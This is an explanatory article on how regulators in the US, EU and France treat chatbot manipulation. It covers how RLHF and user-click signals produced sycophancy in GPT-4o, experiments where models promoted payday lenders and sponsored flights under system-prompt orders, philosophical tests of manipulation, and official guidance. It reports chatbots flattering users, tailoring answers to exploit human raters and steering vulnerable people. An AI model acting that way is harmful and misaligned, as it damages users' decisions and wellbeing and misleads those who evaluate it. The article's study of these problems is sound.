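# Regulators' warnings about manipulation that AI systems learn in training, and about persuasion at scale

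## How conversational AI is trained, and who regulates its influence on people

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. Most run on a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and many ask them about money, health or their relationships. Persuasion, or changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, is hard to avoid in such conversations. Regulators worry mainly about manipulation, which is influence that works by deceiving people, bypassing their judgement or exploiting their weaknesses. Some have warned that a chatbot can learn to manipulate people during training, even if its developers didn't ask for this.

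A person asks a chatbot whether to borrow $3,000 to repair a car, and it replies that a personal loan could be a sensible option. The model may be imitating lenders' web pages in its training text, or it may lean towards yes because human raters gave higher marks to answers that agreed with the person asking. The business that runs the chatbot may have instructed it to recommend a partner bank, or an advertiser may have paid for a place in the conversation. The person cannot tell from the reply why the chatbot gave it, and a regulator usually cannot either without the company's records.

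### From raw text to a finished product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a conversational AI system is built in stages, sometimes by different companies. The first stage is pre-training. Developers gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates and some of the harmful material, and have the model repeatedly predict how a passage continues. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections, called weights. The process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which can continue almost any text in a fitting style. Given a question about a car loan, a base model may continue in the style of a bank's brochure, a debt charity's leaflet or an angry forum thread.

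Although the developer chooses the training text and filters, nobody chooses what the model absorbs from billions or trillions of examples, and some of it is wrong. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) gives an example from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When asked what cold weather tells us about global warming, GPT-3 answered that global warming is a hoax. OpenAI did not choose that answer, which reflected a misconception common in the human writing GPT-3 had learned from.

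Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, and the company scores the answers and updates the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This score is called the reward signal. It can come from an automatic check of a sum, from human ratings, or from clicks on a thumbs-up button. When it comes from people's ratings, or from a second model that predicts those ratings, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

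RLHF can correct some flaws left by pre-training. Burtell and Woodside report that it raised GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from about 29% to 59%. But RLHF can also introduce new habits. The company decides which reward signals to use and how much each one counts. OpenAI says it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules, and whether users like them. But the company does not choose each habit that will earn a high score. A rater may be unable to check whether a loan suits a borrower's budget but still notice that the reply sounds assured and friendly, so training can reward that tone more than correct arithmetic.

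The operator, the business that offers the chatbot, can also control it through a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions placed before the user's first message and usually hidden from the user. Unlike training, the system prompt doesn't change the model's weights. An operator can rewrite it in minutes, and every line is somebody's decision. The operator may not be the company that developed the model. Bengio and colleagues mention a customer-service chatbot that one company designs around another company's model. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, gives priority to OpenAI, then to the developer who builds on the model, then to the user. If a bank builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model, the bank's instructions therefore take priority over the borrower's, within limits that OpenAI sets.

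Training often continues after release, and users' reactions can then become part of the reward signal. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and among other changes added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. The updated model even validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions.

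OpenAI chose to add the clicks and to launch the model although some expert testers felt that it was slightly off, but it had not intended the flattery, which its own rules discouraged. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that even qualities it had wanted, such as being supportive, can have unintended side effects. Staff changed the system prompt as a stopgap on the Sunday night after the release and began restoring the older model the next day. The explanation of the cause is OpenAI's own interpretation, since its account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks.

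### Ordered, invited or learned

Manipulation can enter a chatbot's answers because an operator orders it, because the product's design invites it, or because the model has learned it.

The effect of orders is the easiest to test. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which the system prompt told a general assistant to promote three payday lenders, sponsors that offer small and very expensive short-term loans. The user described being in financial distress. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, older OpenAI models, promoted payday lending in 200 of 200 trials by the researchers' count, and ten models with openly available weights did so in 958 of 1,000.

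Those figures may be too high, because a program counted every reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as promotion, even if the reply warned against such loans. The researchers read 30 random replies and estimated the overcount at below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to support such a precise estimate. Even so, an error large enough to overturn the result seems unlikely.

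Results varied more when the cue was milder. In the same study, a travel assistant working for a site with sponsoring airlines could recommend a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable one at $500 to $700. The ten open models chose the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. All ten received the same kinds of instruction, so how well an order to steer users works presumably depends on what the model learned in training. When users first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average fell to 1.0%.

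Advertising in today's chatbots is mostly more open. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), a survey of official platform documents as of May 2026, describes labelled ads that companies keep visually separate from the answer. According to the survey, no publicly documented system was known to auction space inside the generated text itself. OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it promises that ads do not influence answers, although it matches them to the topic of the conversation and to past chats. It also pledges in *Our approach to the Model Spec* never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity.

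OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) let approved US advertisers promote personal loans, car loans and mortgages case by case, but bar ads from conversations that reveal serious financial hardship. A calm question about financing a car could therefore draw a lender's ad, while a message about unpaid rent should not. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI stopped blocking ads near financial advice by default. It also covers a count by SE Ranking, which sells ad tracking, that found ads on about 26% of 50,006 commercial prompts in July. The count could not show whether any ads ran beside the conversations that the rules protect, so outsiders have little evidence besides the company's word.

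A product's design encourages manipulation when the company chooses a goal or feature that succeeds if users give way, and doesn't limit how the system gets them to do so. Xiaoice, created by Microsoft's Asian arm, is a companion chatbot, designed for an ongoing personal or emotional relationship. Its makers optimised it for the number of conversation turns per session. Burtell and Woodside cite an in-house study in which it reached 23 turns, compared with nine in text-message conversations between people. That number can rise because people enjoy the conversation, but also because the chatbot makes a lonely person reluctant to leave. A lender who judged a chatbot by completed loan applications would create a similar incentive to manipulate users.

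Learned manipulation is manipulative behaviour that a system acquires from its training data or reward signal without being instructed to manipulate. The flattering version of GPT-4o may be an example, though people disagree on whether flattery is manipulation. Learned manipulation is also hard to separate from manipulation by design, because even a model trained to prolong conversations learns its specific tactics from the data or reward signal. A workable test is to ask what the company chose. A company that trains for conversation length has chosen a goal that can conflict with the user's interest from the start, whereas OpenAI took thumbs-up clicks as a sign of good answers and found that they sometimes rewarded agreeable ones. Applying the test requires evidence about decisions inside the company, which a transcript of the loan conversation would not provide.

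### Public bodies and the weight of their documents

No single authority is responsible for how chatbots influence people. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, comes closest because it enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC can investigate companies, sue them and place them under binding orders. Companies usually face fines only if they break such an order or a more specific rule.

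State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, enforce their own consumer protection laws and can act without waiting for the FTC. State and federal authorities sometimes disagree. Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) quotes a February 2026 memorandum in which Connecticut's attorney general stressed that antidiscrimination law applies to algorithms as it does to people. In July the FTC (2026) criticised Colorado's AI law for apparently coercing companies into altering their models' output, and argued that federal regulation overrides such a law where the two conflict.

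In the European Union, data protection authorities in the member states enforce the General Data Protection Regulation. They can act only when personal data is involved, as it is in a conversation about someone's debts. They can order a company to stop processing such data, as Italy's authority did in February 2023 with the developer of the companion chatbot Replika, and they can impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its provider. National market surveillance authorities oversee most finished systems and enforce the Act's ban on certain manipulative practices.

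Government advisory councils, such as the German Ethics Council, write opinions that ministers and parliaments are free to ignore. Scientific institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models and publish findings that regulators can use as evidence, but they don't make rules or impose penalties. Staff of that institute also serve in the secretariat of the report by Bengio and colleagues, which makes no specific policy recommendations.

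The legal force of a warning depends on the type of document it appears in. A court or an authority can enforce a binding rule against a company, such as Section 5, the AI Act or an order to a single firm. Guidance explains how an authority reads a rule and creates no new duties. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is a proposal, one step short of guidance. The official record of July 2026 lists it with a request for comments and no effective date. In a passage quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC takes aim at AI accuracy* (2026), the agency contends that companies are likely to deceive consumers if they steer their systems' outputs towards objectives that users have not set and would not reasonably expect. A company breaks no law by ignoring the proposal itself, but the proposal indicates how the FTC may apply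 Section 5, which is binding.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to report on how they test and monitor the effects of companion-like chatbots on children and teenagers. The order was part of a fact-finding inquiry, and the agency had not accused any of the companies of an offence.

*The Luring Test* (Atleson, 2023), a staff blog post, has the least legal weight. Atleson warned firms against using generative AI in ways that, "deliberately or not", steer people into harmful decisions, and he listed finances as his first example. The FTC describes the text as a Business Blog post by one of its attorneys, and it is not binding. However, its wording covers manipulation that a system learns in training, which the FTC's 2026 proposal does not clearly cover. According to Mondaq, the FTC distinguishes in that proposal between deliberate design choices and false outputs caused by technical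 limitations, and does not consider the latter a violation by themselves. A chatbot that has learned to tell borrowers what they want to hear does not fit well into either category.

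## The line between persuasion and manipulation

People can agree on everything a chatbot did and still disagree on whether it manipulated anyone, because they use different tests for manipulation. Four imaginary cases help compare the tests.

- A smoker signs up for a health service's stop-smoking bot. The bot tells him only true things but picks them for their emotional force. It shows him photographs of diseased lungs and asks who will take his daughter to school if he dies.
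- A chatbot argues with a woman who opposes a new tram line in her city. In ten minutes it makes forty factual claims, six of them false, and she changes her mind.
- A companion chatbot tells a lonely widower every evening that he is wiser and funnier than other people. He knows that he is talking to a program, enjoys the praise and often stays up later than he had planned.
- A shopping assistant recommends a vacuum cleaner under a clear label that names the manufacturer as a sponsor. It describes the product accurately but lists it above a cheaper model that cleans just as well.

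### Working definitions and two kinds of harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation as influence that serves some goal and that the person does not fully notice or understand. Rational persuasion relies on honest, rational arguments and leads the person to authentically endorse the new belief. The report calls the distinction contentious in practice, since researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Some influence also fits neither definition. The smoker fully understands what the bot is trying to do, so the bot isn't manipulating him under the first definition, but a question about his daughter isn't much of a rational argument either.

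In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) apply the terms "rationally persuasive" and "manipulative" to a system's outputs rather than to the act of influencing. A rationally persuasive output is likely to shape, reinforce or change what users believe, prefer or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output is likely to have the same kind of effect, but it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair the user's decision-making. Neither definition mentions intentions. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, acknowledge that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits but also shames a client about their body.

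The same paper distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is damage to a person's autonomy or reasoning caused by the way the influence works. Outcome harm is damage that follows from what the person then believes or does. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that manipulation involves process harm and rational persuasion does not, though either can lead to outcome harm. For example, an AI system might give someone excellent reasons to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder. In the tram debate, the woman suffers process harm from the false claims even if the tram line turns out to be a good idea.

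El-Sayed and colleagues want developers to pay more attention to process harm, partly because outcomes vary so much between people. Advice to count calories may help one user but endanger another who is already underweight. Anyone who tests a model, as Google DeepMind did in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), has to decide whether to measure the process, the outcome or both.

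They also claim widespread agreement that the process harms of manipulation are bad, which overstates the consensus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised in March 2026) covers the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's argument that manipulation isn't even typically bad. He counts as manipulation many small acts that calm people's insecurities or smooth over awkward moments. A more common view is that manipulation is presumptively wrong, although other considerations can sometimes outweigh or cancel the wrong.

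### Four tests and where they disagree

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), the best-known defenders of the hidden-influence test, define manipulation in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* as influence that people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A second test is whether the influence bypasses reason, as many people imagine subliminal advertising does. The philosopher Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that manipulators either deceive people or play on a supposed weakness. Under Robert Goodin's 1980 test, an influence is manipulative if it is deceptive and goes against the person's presumed will.

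Recent AI research often blends these ideas. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, describes manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, and adds that it often works covertly, by obscuring the influencer's intentions or getting around careful scrutiny. Applied one at a time to the four cases, the tests give different results:

| Case | Is the influence hidden? | Does it bypass reason? | Does it exploit a weakness? | Does it work against the person's goals? |
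|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-smoking bot | No | Partly, through fear | Arguably, his fears for his daughter | No |
| Tram debate | Partly: she can't tell which claims are false | No | Yes, if she has no time to check | Yes, if she wants an accurate picture |
| Companion chatbot | Partly: he may not know why it flatters him | Partly, through affection | Yes, his loneliness | Depends on when one asks him |
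| Shopping assistant | Not the payment | No | Probably not | Yes, if she wants to save money |

The stop-smoking bot shows why manipulation is poorly defined as influence that bypasses reason. Almost no influence skips deliberation altogether, so a definition that requires this would exclude even guilt trips, whose targets can still think about what to do. But if the definition covers every non-rational influence, it includes graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking and dressing up for a job interview, both of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as counterexamples.

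Robert Noggle proposed a more workable account in 1996, in which manipulating someone means trying to give them a belief, desire or emotion that falls short of the standards for it. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Fear suits a smoker's situation, so on this account the bot isn't manipulating him unless it tries to make him far more afraid than the facts warrant.

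The smoker also asked for help, so the bot is serving his own goal. Suppose he had never asked, and his bank's chatbot began frightening him about smoking because someone had decided it would do him good. Quitting would still benefit him, but few philosophers think a benefit to the target settles whether manipulation is wrong. The encyclopedia discusses a man who manipulates a woman to keep her from returning to an abusive partner. His manipulation may be right on balance, but it would have been better to find another way to help her.

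In the tram debate, the chatbot succeeds because the woman reasons carefully from false premises, so it does not bypass her reasoning. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulation in general works this way, by turning people's ability to respond to reasons against them. Accounts that treat manipulation as trickery also cover the case, but their defenders disagree about whether the manipulator must know that the reasons are bad. Claudia Mills requires this knowledge, while Jason Hanna requires only that the reasons be bad. The disagreement matters for a chatbot because it may be repeating an error from its training text.

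Removing the six false claims might not be enough. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that people can manipulate with true statements, for example by mentioning recent plane crashes to keep someone off a flight. El-Sayed and colleagues regard arguments in technical language that the listener can't follow as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. The number of claims may matter in a similar way, because nobody can check forty claims about the tram line in ten minutes, even if each one is clear.

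The tests differ most in the case of the companion chatbot. The widower knows that the chatbot is a program and can see that it flatters him, but he may not know that the company trained it to prolong conversations. Carroll and colleagues ask what a person must be unaware of for influence to count as covert: how the system decides, how its developers trained it, or that it is present. If being unaware of the training is enough, nearly every chatbot influences people covertly.

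Openness doesn't rule out manipulation either. Nagging and emotional blackmail are usually obvious to the target, and a companion chatbot that begged the widower not to log off would hide very little. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warn that relying on it sometimes backfires.

The weakness test gives a clearer answer because the flattery appeals to his loneliness, but he likes it, and most comforting conversation also appeals to some need. El-Sayed and colleagues list praise, flattery and sycophancy among the features that build trust and rapport, which can make people more receptive to good arguments as well as to manipulation. They see an added risk of deception in AI companions because, in their view, AI systems can only create the illusion of having emotions or bonds with people.

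Whether the flattery works against the widower's goals depends on when he is asked. At eleven at night he wants to keep talking, but the next morning he may wish he had gone to bed. Noggle's newer theory, the Mistake Account, treats pressure as manipulative when it works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which may be what happens to the widower. Carroll and colleagues discuss asking users how much time they would like to spend on a service next month, and later asking whether they approve of how they have changed. The later answer is weaker evidence because months of flattery could have shaped it.

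The shopping assistant may be manipulating the shopper despite the label. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence is persuasion, not manipulation, if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents to it. The label discloses only the payment, so the shopper may not realise that the assistant put the sponsor's product above an equally good and cheaper one. Her assent may therefore not cover the part of the influence that costs her money.

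A defender of the assistant could reply that some product has to come first, but that does not justify choosing an order that exploits shoppers' habit of taking the first suggestion. Defenders of nudges, which are subtle, non-coercive ways of getting people to make better choices, similarly argue that some food has to be at eye level in a cafeteria. The encyclopedia answers them with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

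Scholars have responded to such disagreements in several ways. Rudinow defined manipulation as involving either deception or the exploitation of weakness, which covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Felicia Ackerman and Cohen deny that any list of necessary and sufficient conditions can capture manipulation. Cohen argues that influences resemble the clearest examples of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who proposes a right against manipulation, thinks the law needs only an approximate definition of the forms that governments should regulate.

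Sunstein's approach is the most practical for regulators, who can forbid false product claims or undisclosed payments without defining manipulation. It helps less with the companion chatbot, because compliments and affection are harmless in most conversations and a rule would have to specify when they do harm.

### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Many definitions also include a condition about the manipulator's state of mind. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, notes that Noggle's account covers acts in which an agent intentionally influences someone's attitudes. Conditions of this kind support an argument that purely learned manipulation, which no person intended, cannot exist:

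1. Manipulation requires someone who intends to influence another person in a certain way.
2. A chatbot has no intentions.
3. When a chatbot learns a tactic in training, it can happen that neither its developer nor its operator intended the tactic.
4. In such a case nobody manipulates the user, however much the conversation looks like manipulation.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

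The first premise probably demands too much. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how, and may be unaware of having that aim. Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to neglectful relatives. The presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Young children can also behave manipulatively before they can form complicated plans. But Joan and the children have minds and wants, so these examples weaken the premise without showing that a chatbot can manipulate.

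A bolder reply is that manipulation depends on how the influence works, whatever anyone intended. In the Cardiff University post *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, philosophers describe a counterexample to the simplest version of this view. A person's behaviour suddenly makes a man called Daniel want to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. This influence bypasses Daniel's rational decision-making, but the philosophers do not think the person has manipulated him. They are optimistic that a better version of the view can exclude Daniel's case and still cover manipulative algorithms.

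One way to tell the cases apart is to ask why the influence occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and selects those that increase a target behaviour, such as time on a platform. If notifications that make people feel guilty work best, the algorithm will keep them because of their effect on users. If the effect on Daniel was an accident, it was not selected in this way. Carroll and colleagues would say the algorithm has an incentive, by which they mean that a behaviour increases the reward a system receives during training. The companion would also have had an incentive to flatter if the model learned flattery because users who heard it kept talking.

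Selection can't account for every case. A language model can pick up manipulative dialogue from the novels in its pre-training text, although pre-training doesn't reward it for influencing anyone. Whether the resulting behaviour is manipulation has to be judged by how it works on the user. An incentive is not enough by itself either. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that stumbles on a covert and harmful tactic while exploring at random. They think it would be too lax to count a single such accident as manipulation, even if the system's objective rewards the tactic.

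They suggest a way to separate accidents from systematic behaviour, which also challenges the second premise. They say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. By this they make no claim about consciousness or moral status. A chatbot could have intent in this sense if it worked out that praise would keep the widower talking and praised him for that reason.

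This kind of intent is hard to measure. Some proposed definitions require researchers to know what the system predicts and which results it favours, but language models don't store this information in a form that people can easily read. Carroll and colleagues see promise in testing for intent indirectly, by changing how a system's actions affect people and checking whether the system adapts to keep its influence. If praise stopped working on the widower and the chatbot switched to making him feel guilty, that would be some evidence of planning.

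The third premise, an assumption about the people involved, is sometimes false. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) attributes a system's incentive and intention to its designer, who may have built a platform to keep people there when they would rather leave. The paper suggests that foreseeable harm might replace intention, as in negligence, but acknowledges that intention is harder to attribute when a system acts autonomously from its designer. Michael Klenk's account of manipulation relies less on intention. He describes manipulators as influencing people without caring whether their method reveals reasons to those people. A company that trained an AI companion only to lengthen conversations and never checked how it did so might fit this description.

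Some philosophers maintain that manipulation requires intention, so they say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence is "manipulation-like". The widower loses sleep whichever term is correct, and the process harm that El-Sayed and colleagues describe doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. The choice of term matters more when a law prohibits manipulation without defining it, because a company could argue that its chatbot has no intentions and therefore can't manipulate. The EU AI Act leaves less room for this argument because its ban refers to a technique's effect as well as its objective.

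## What regulators mean when they call manipulation built in

An official who calls manipulation built in may mean that a company gave its chatbot features that win people's trust, such as a first name or a warm voice. The official may also mean that the model developed a habit of flattering people because training rewarded flattery. A company can remove a feature at any time, but it may not know about a habit until users complain. US, European and French authorities issued warnings between 2023 and 2026 that differ in which meaning they use, and some treat features and habits as the same thing.

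### Trust that a chatbot has not earned

Atleson opens the May 2023 FTC staff post with the film *Ex Machina*, in which a robot manipulates someone into freeing it and then leaves that person locked up. He remarks that the robot was designed to manipulate the person's emotions and, "oops, that's what it did". The robot's designer intended the manipulation but did not foresee its result.

Atleson writes that many real chatbots offering information, advice, support and companionship are "effectively built to persuade", mostly because people trust them. Some of that trust comes from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answers too much because machines seem impartial. A borrower who would wonder what commission a human broker earns may accept the same advice from a chatbot without question. Trust also comes from anthropomorphism, or treating something nonhuman as if it were human.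 Atleson thinks people may trust a chatbot more when its designers have it use personal pronouns and emojis, and that they could easily come to believe it understands them and is on their side.

Both explanations can apply to one conversation, even though a machine that seems impartial shouldn't also seem to be on anyone's side. The borrower may trust the chatbot's interest calculation because a computer did it, and its encouragement because it sounds like a friend. Atleson calls the result a "built-in advantage" for companies, which can use trust that their product has done nothing to earn. A company still has to decide whether to use that trust to sell loans.

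Atleson attributes the traits behind this trust to design. That is plausible for emojis, which an operator can forbid in one line of the system prompt. It is less certain for tone. He writes that designers made chatbots answer confidently even when the answers are fictional, but a model can also pick up a confident tone in training. He doesn't discuss training, so his account doesn't distinguish deliberate traits from unintended ones.

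Atleson's phrase "deliberately or not" doesn't separate learned manipulation from manipulation introduced by a firm's staff either, because it describes how firms use the tools. A lender could steer people without meaning to because its chatbot had learned to play down repayment costs, or because its staff had written a careless system prompt. The phrase covers learned manipulation only because it leaves the cause open. The same is true of his working test, under which manipulation can be deceptive or unfair when it causes people to act against their intended goals.

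Atleson relies on earlier FTC cases about design elements that trick people into harmful choices in financial offers, in-game purchases and attempts to cancel a service. In those cases, a person had designed the misleading screen. The cases show that the agency is willing to act against manipulative design, but not that chatbots manipulate anyone, and Atleson cites no experiment on chatbots.

Much of what Atleson asks for is disclosure. He wants companies to keep paid content distinct from the rest of a chatbot's output, and to tell people when a commercial relationship steers an answer and whether they are talking to a machine. Disclosure helps against manipulation that an operator has ordered, because the operator knows about it, but a company can't disclose a learned habit that it hasn't noticed. Atleson's request that companies monitor the actual use and effects of their tools is more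 useful against such habits. He adds that a company would find it harder to convince the FTC that it had assessed the risks if it had just dismissed its AI ethics staff.

### Manipulation that no provider intended

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) address the absence of intent more directly. The Commission published them in February and formally adopted them in July. They cover the bans in the AI Act. Like other guidance, they are not binding, as Pingen points out in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

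One of the bans covers "purposefully manipulative" techniques. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission takes the phrase to cover techniques that are designed to influence, alter or control someone's behaviour, or that objectively aim to do so. An outsider can infer an objective aim from how a technique works, without evidence of what the company intended.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the part of the guidelines that matters most for learned manipulation. The ban would apply to a system that manipulates people even if neither its provider nor its deployer, the Act's term for an operator, intended harm. The exception is when the result was incidental and the company had taken appropriate measures to prevent and reduce it.

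Suppose a provider trains a loan chatbot on customers' ratings, and the chatbot learns to soothe people about their repayments because soothed customers rate it highly. The provider could not escape the ban just by proving that nobody asked for this. It would have to argue that the soothing was incidental and show what precautions it had taken. A single odd reply might well be incidental, but that would be harder to argue for a pattern that runs through thousands of conversations because training rewarded it. The ban also has other conditions, including significant harm, so much unintended manipulation would remain lawful.

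This reading covers both ways a model can learn to manipulate. The exception depends on the result and the precautions, so it does not matter whether the soothing came from sales patter in the training text or from customers' ratings. A provider still needs to know the cause to choose precautions, because it can filter training text, but a flawed reward signal calls for different ratings or a different way of combining them. Freshfields and the Future of Privacy Forum pick out more mechanical examples, such as images that flash past too quickly to notice, messages masked by other sounds, and background audio that makes people anxious. Somebody normally has to put these into a product on purpose.

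The guidelines also make an exception for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a system that misleads people in this way does not break the ban if its provider has told them that it might. The exception is reasonable for plain errors but hard to apply to learned manipulation. For example, the loan chatbot might wrongly tell a borrower that she can repay early without a fee. She would see the same sentence whether the model had got the fact wrong or had learned that borrowers give good ratings to replies that mention no fees.

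An investigator could check many such errors to look for the difference. If the chatbot invented fees about as often as it left them out, ignorance would be the likely explanation. If nearly all its errors were ones borrowers would be glad to hear, a habit learned from their approval would be more likely, though biased training text could also produce that pattern.

To avoid breaching the ban, providers and deployers can make their systems transparent, give users controls, comply with other relevant laws, and follow state-of-the-art practices and industry standards. The Forum says these practices can help prevent and reduce unintended harm. The guidelines interpret a statute, so their authority doesn't depend on evidence that any particular chatbot has manipulated people.

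### Flattery as a defect and as a lever

In December 2025, American state attorneys general sent a letter to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies, demanding better quality control and other safeguards for chatbots. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) puts the number of signatories at 42. Anthropic, Apple and the developer of Replika also received the letter, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*. In the opening paragraph, quoted in Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs*, the officials express serious concern about a rise in "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and about disturbing reports of conversations with children.

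*40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, attributes sycophantic outputs to a model single-mindedly pursuing human approval, including by tailoring its responses to "exploit human evaluators". These evaluators rate answers in RLHF, and a model exploits them when an assured or agreeable tone earns it higher ratings than the content deserves. On this account, a model can learn to manipulate people even if the company that trained it never wanted it to flatter them.

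According to the same summary, the attorneys general also call these outputs "dark patterns". A dark pattern is a design feature that tricks or pressures users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a website that lets people subscribe with one click but hides the cancel button four pages deep. Somebody decided where to put that button. A model that has learned to exploit its raters has no such deliberately placed feature, although somebody did decide to train it on ratings. The label therefore suggests a deliberate design that the description of sycophancy doesn't require.

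The difference may matter less for the legal duties that the attorneys general invoke. Fox Rothschild lists duties to warn users of risks and to avoid marketing defective products. A manufacturer has to deal with a defect such as faulty brakes even if nobody wanted it. On this view, a company could be liable for a model that flatters people dangerously, whether the company planned the flattery, tolerated it or missed it. The attorneys general want companies to check at the design stage that they comply with the law, and to keep monitoring after release. Inside Investigator says they are threatening civil and even criminal prosecution if companies don't create adequate safeguards.

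Their evidence consists mainly of individual tragedies. PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025) lists suicides of teenagers, a murder-suicide, hospitalisations for psychosis and cases of domestic violence among the incidents that preceded the letter. These cases are grave enough to justify demanding safeguards before anyone fully understands the cause, but they are weaker evidence about what happened inside the models. Some of these people might have come to harm without a chatbot. Where a chatbot did contribute, we can't tell from a list of incidents whether it flattered someone because it was trained on people's ratings, because its operator had given it an affectionate character, or because it went along with a story the user had begun.

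French experts put more weight on design and the business behind it. CIANum, France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, set up a group of nine experts after a request from the minister for AI in February 2026. An AI researcher and two psychiatrists, one of them an addiction specialist, chaired the group. It held 55 hearings with health professionals, researchers, companies, regulators and child protection organisations, and delivered its report to President Macron on 10 November 2026. The report is 177 pages long, according to Aleteia's *Trois inquiétudes d’experts face à l’IA générative* (2026).

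CIANum's own report, *Protéger sans empêcher*, links flattery and excessive anthropomorphism to emotional dependence, especially on AI companions. Its table of contents describes anthropomorphism and flattery as powerful levers of engagement and attributes increased mental-health risks to design choices. The word "levers" suggests that flattery is used deliberately to keep people on a service, whereas in the American letter it looked like a training defect.

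The Council reports that 92% of adolescents admit to spending more time on these tools than they would like. If so, many of them resemble the widower whose companion keeps him up late, and the figure supports the worry that people are acting against their own goals. It can't show why they stayed. Flattery may have been the reason, but so may homework, boredom or a useful answer.

Other parts of the French report concern different kinds of influence. One covers the use of generative AI to manipulate information on a large scale, which is manipulation that somebody orders. Another describes a "cognitive debt" that people build up when they hand over thinking and decisions to a machine. CIANum cites MIT researchers for a 55% reduction in what it calls cognitive amplitude when people write with chatbots. That figure concerns how much people think for themselves and would not show that a chatbot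 had changed anyone's mind. CIANum also reports that 16% of French people used generative AI to refine their vote in the last municipal elections, but using a chatbot to compare candidates is different from being manipulated by it.

The experts made 18 recommendations, based on the principle that the burden of protection should not fall on users or the people around them. KultureGeek's *Une commission veut encadrer les chatbots IA en France* describes many of them:

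- The law should forbid design techniques that exploit psychological vulnerabilities to encourage compulsive use.
- Companies should switch off by default any features that simulate human emotions, flatter excessively or suggest an exclusive relationship.
- Independent evaluators should test chatbots before release, and companies should have to demonstrate that their models don't exploit users' vulnerabilities. Regular checks should follow, particularly after major changes.
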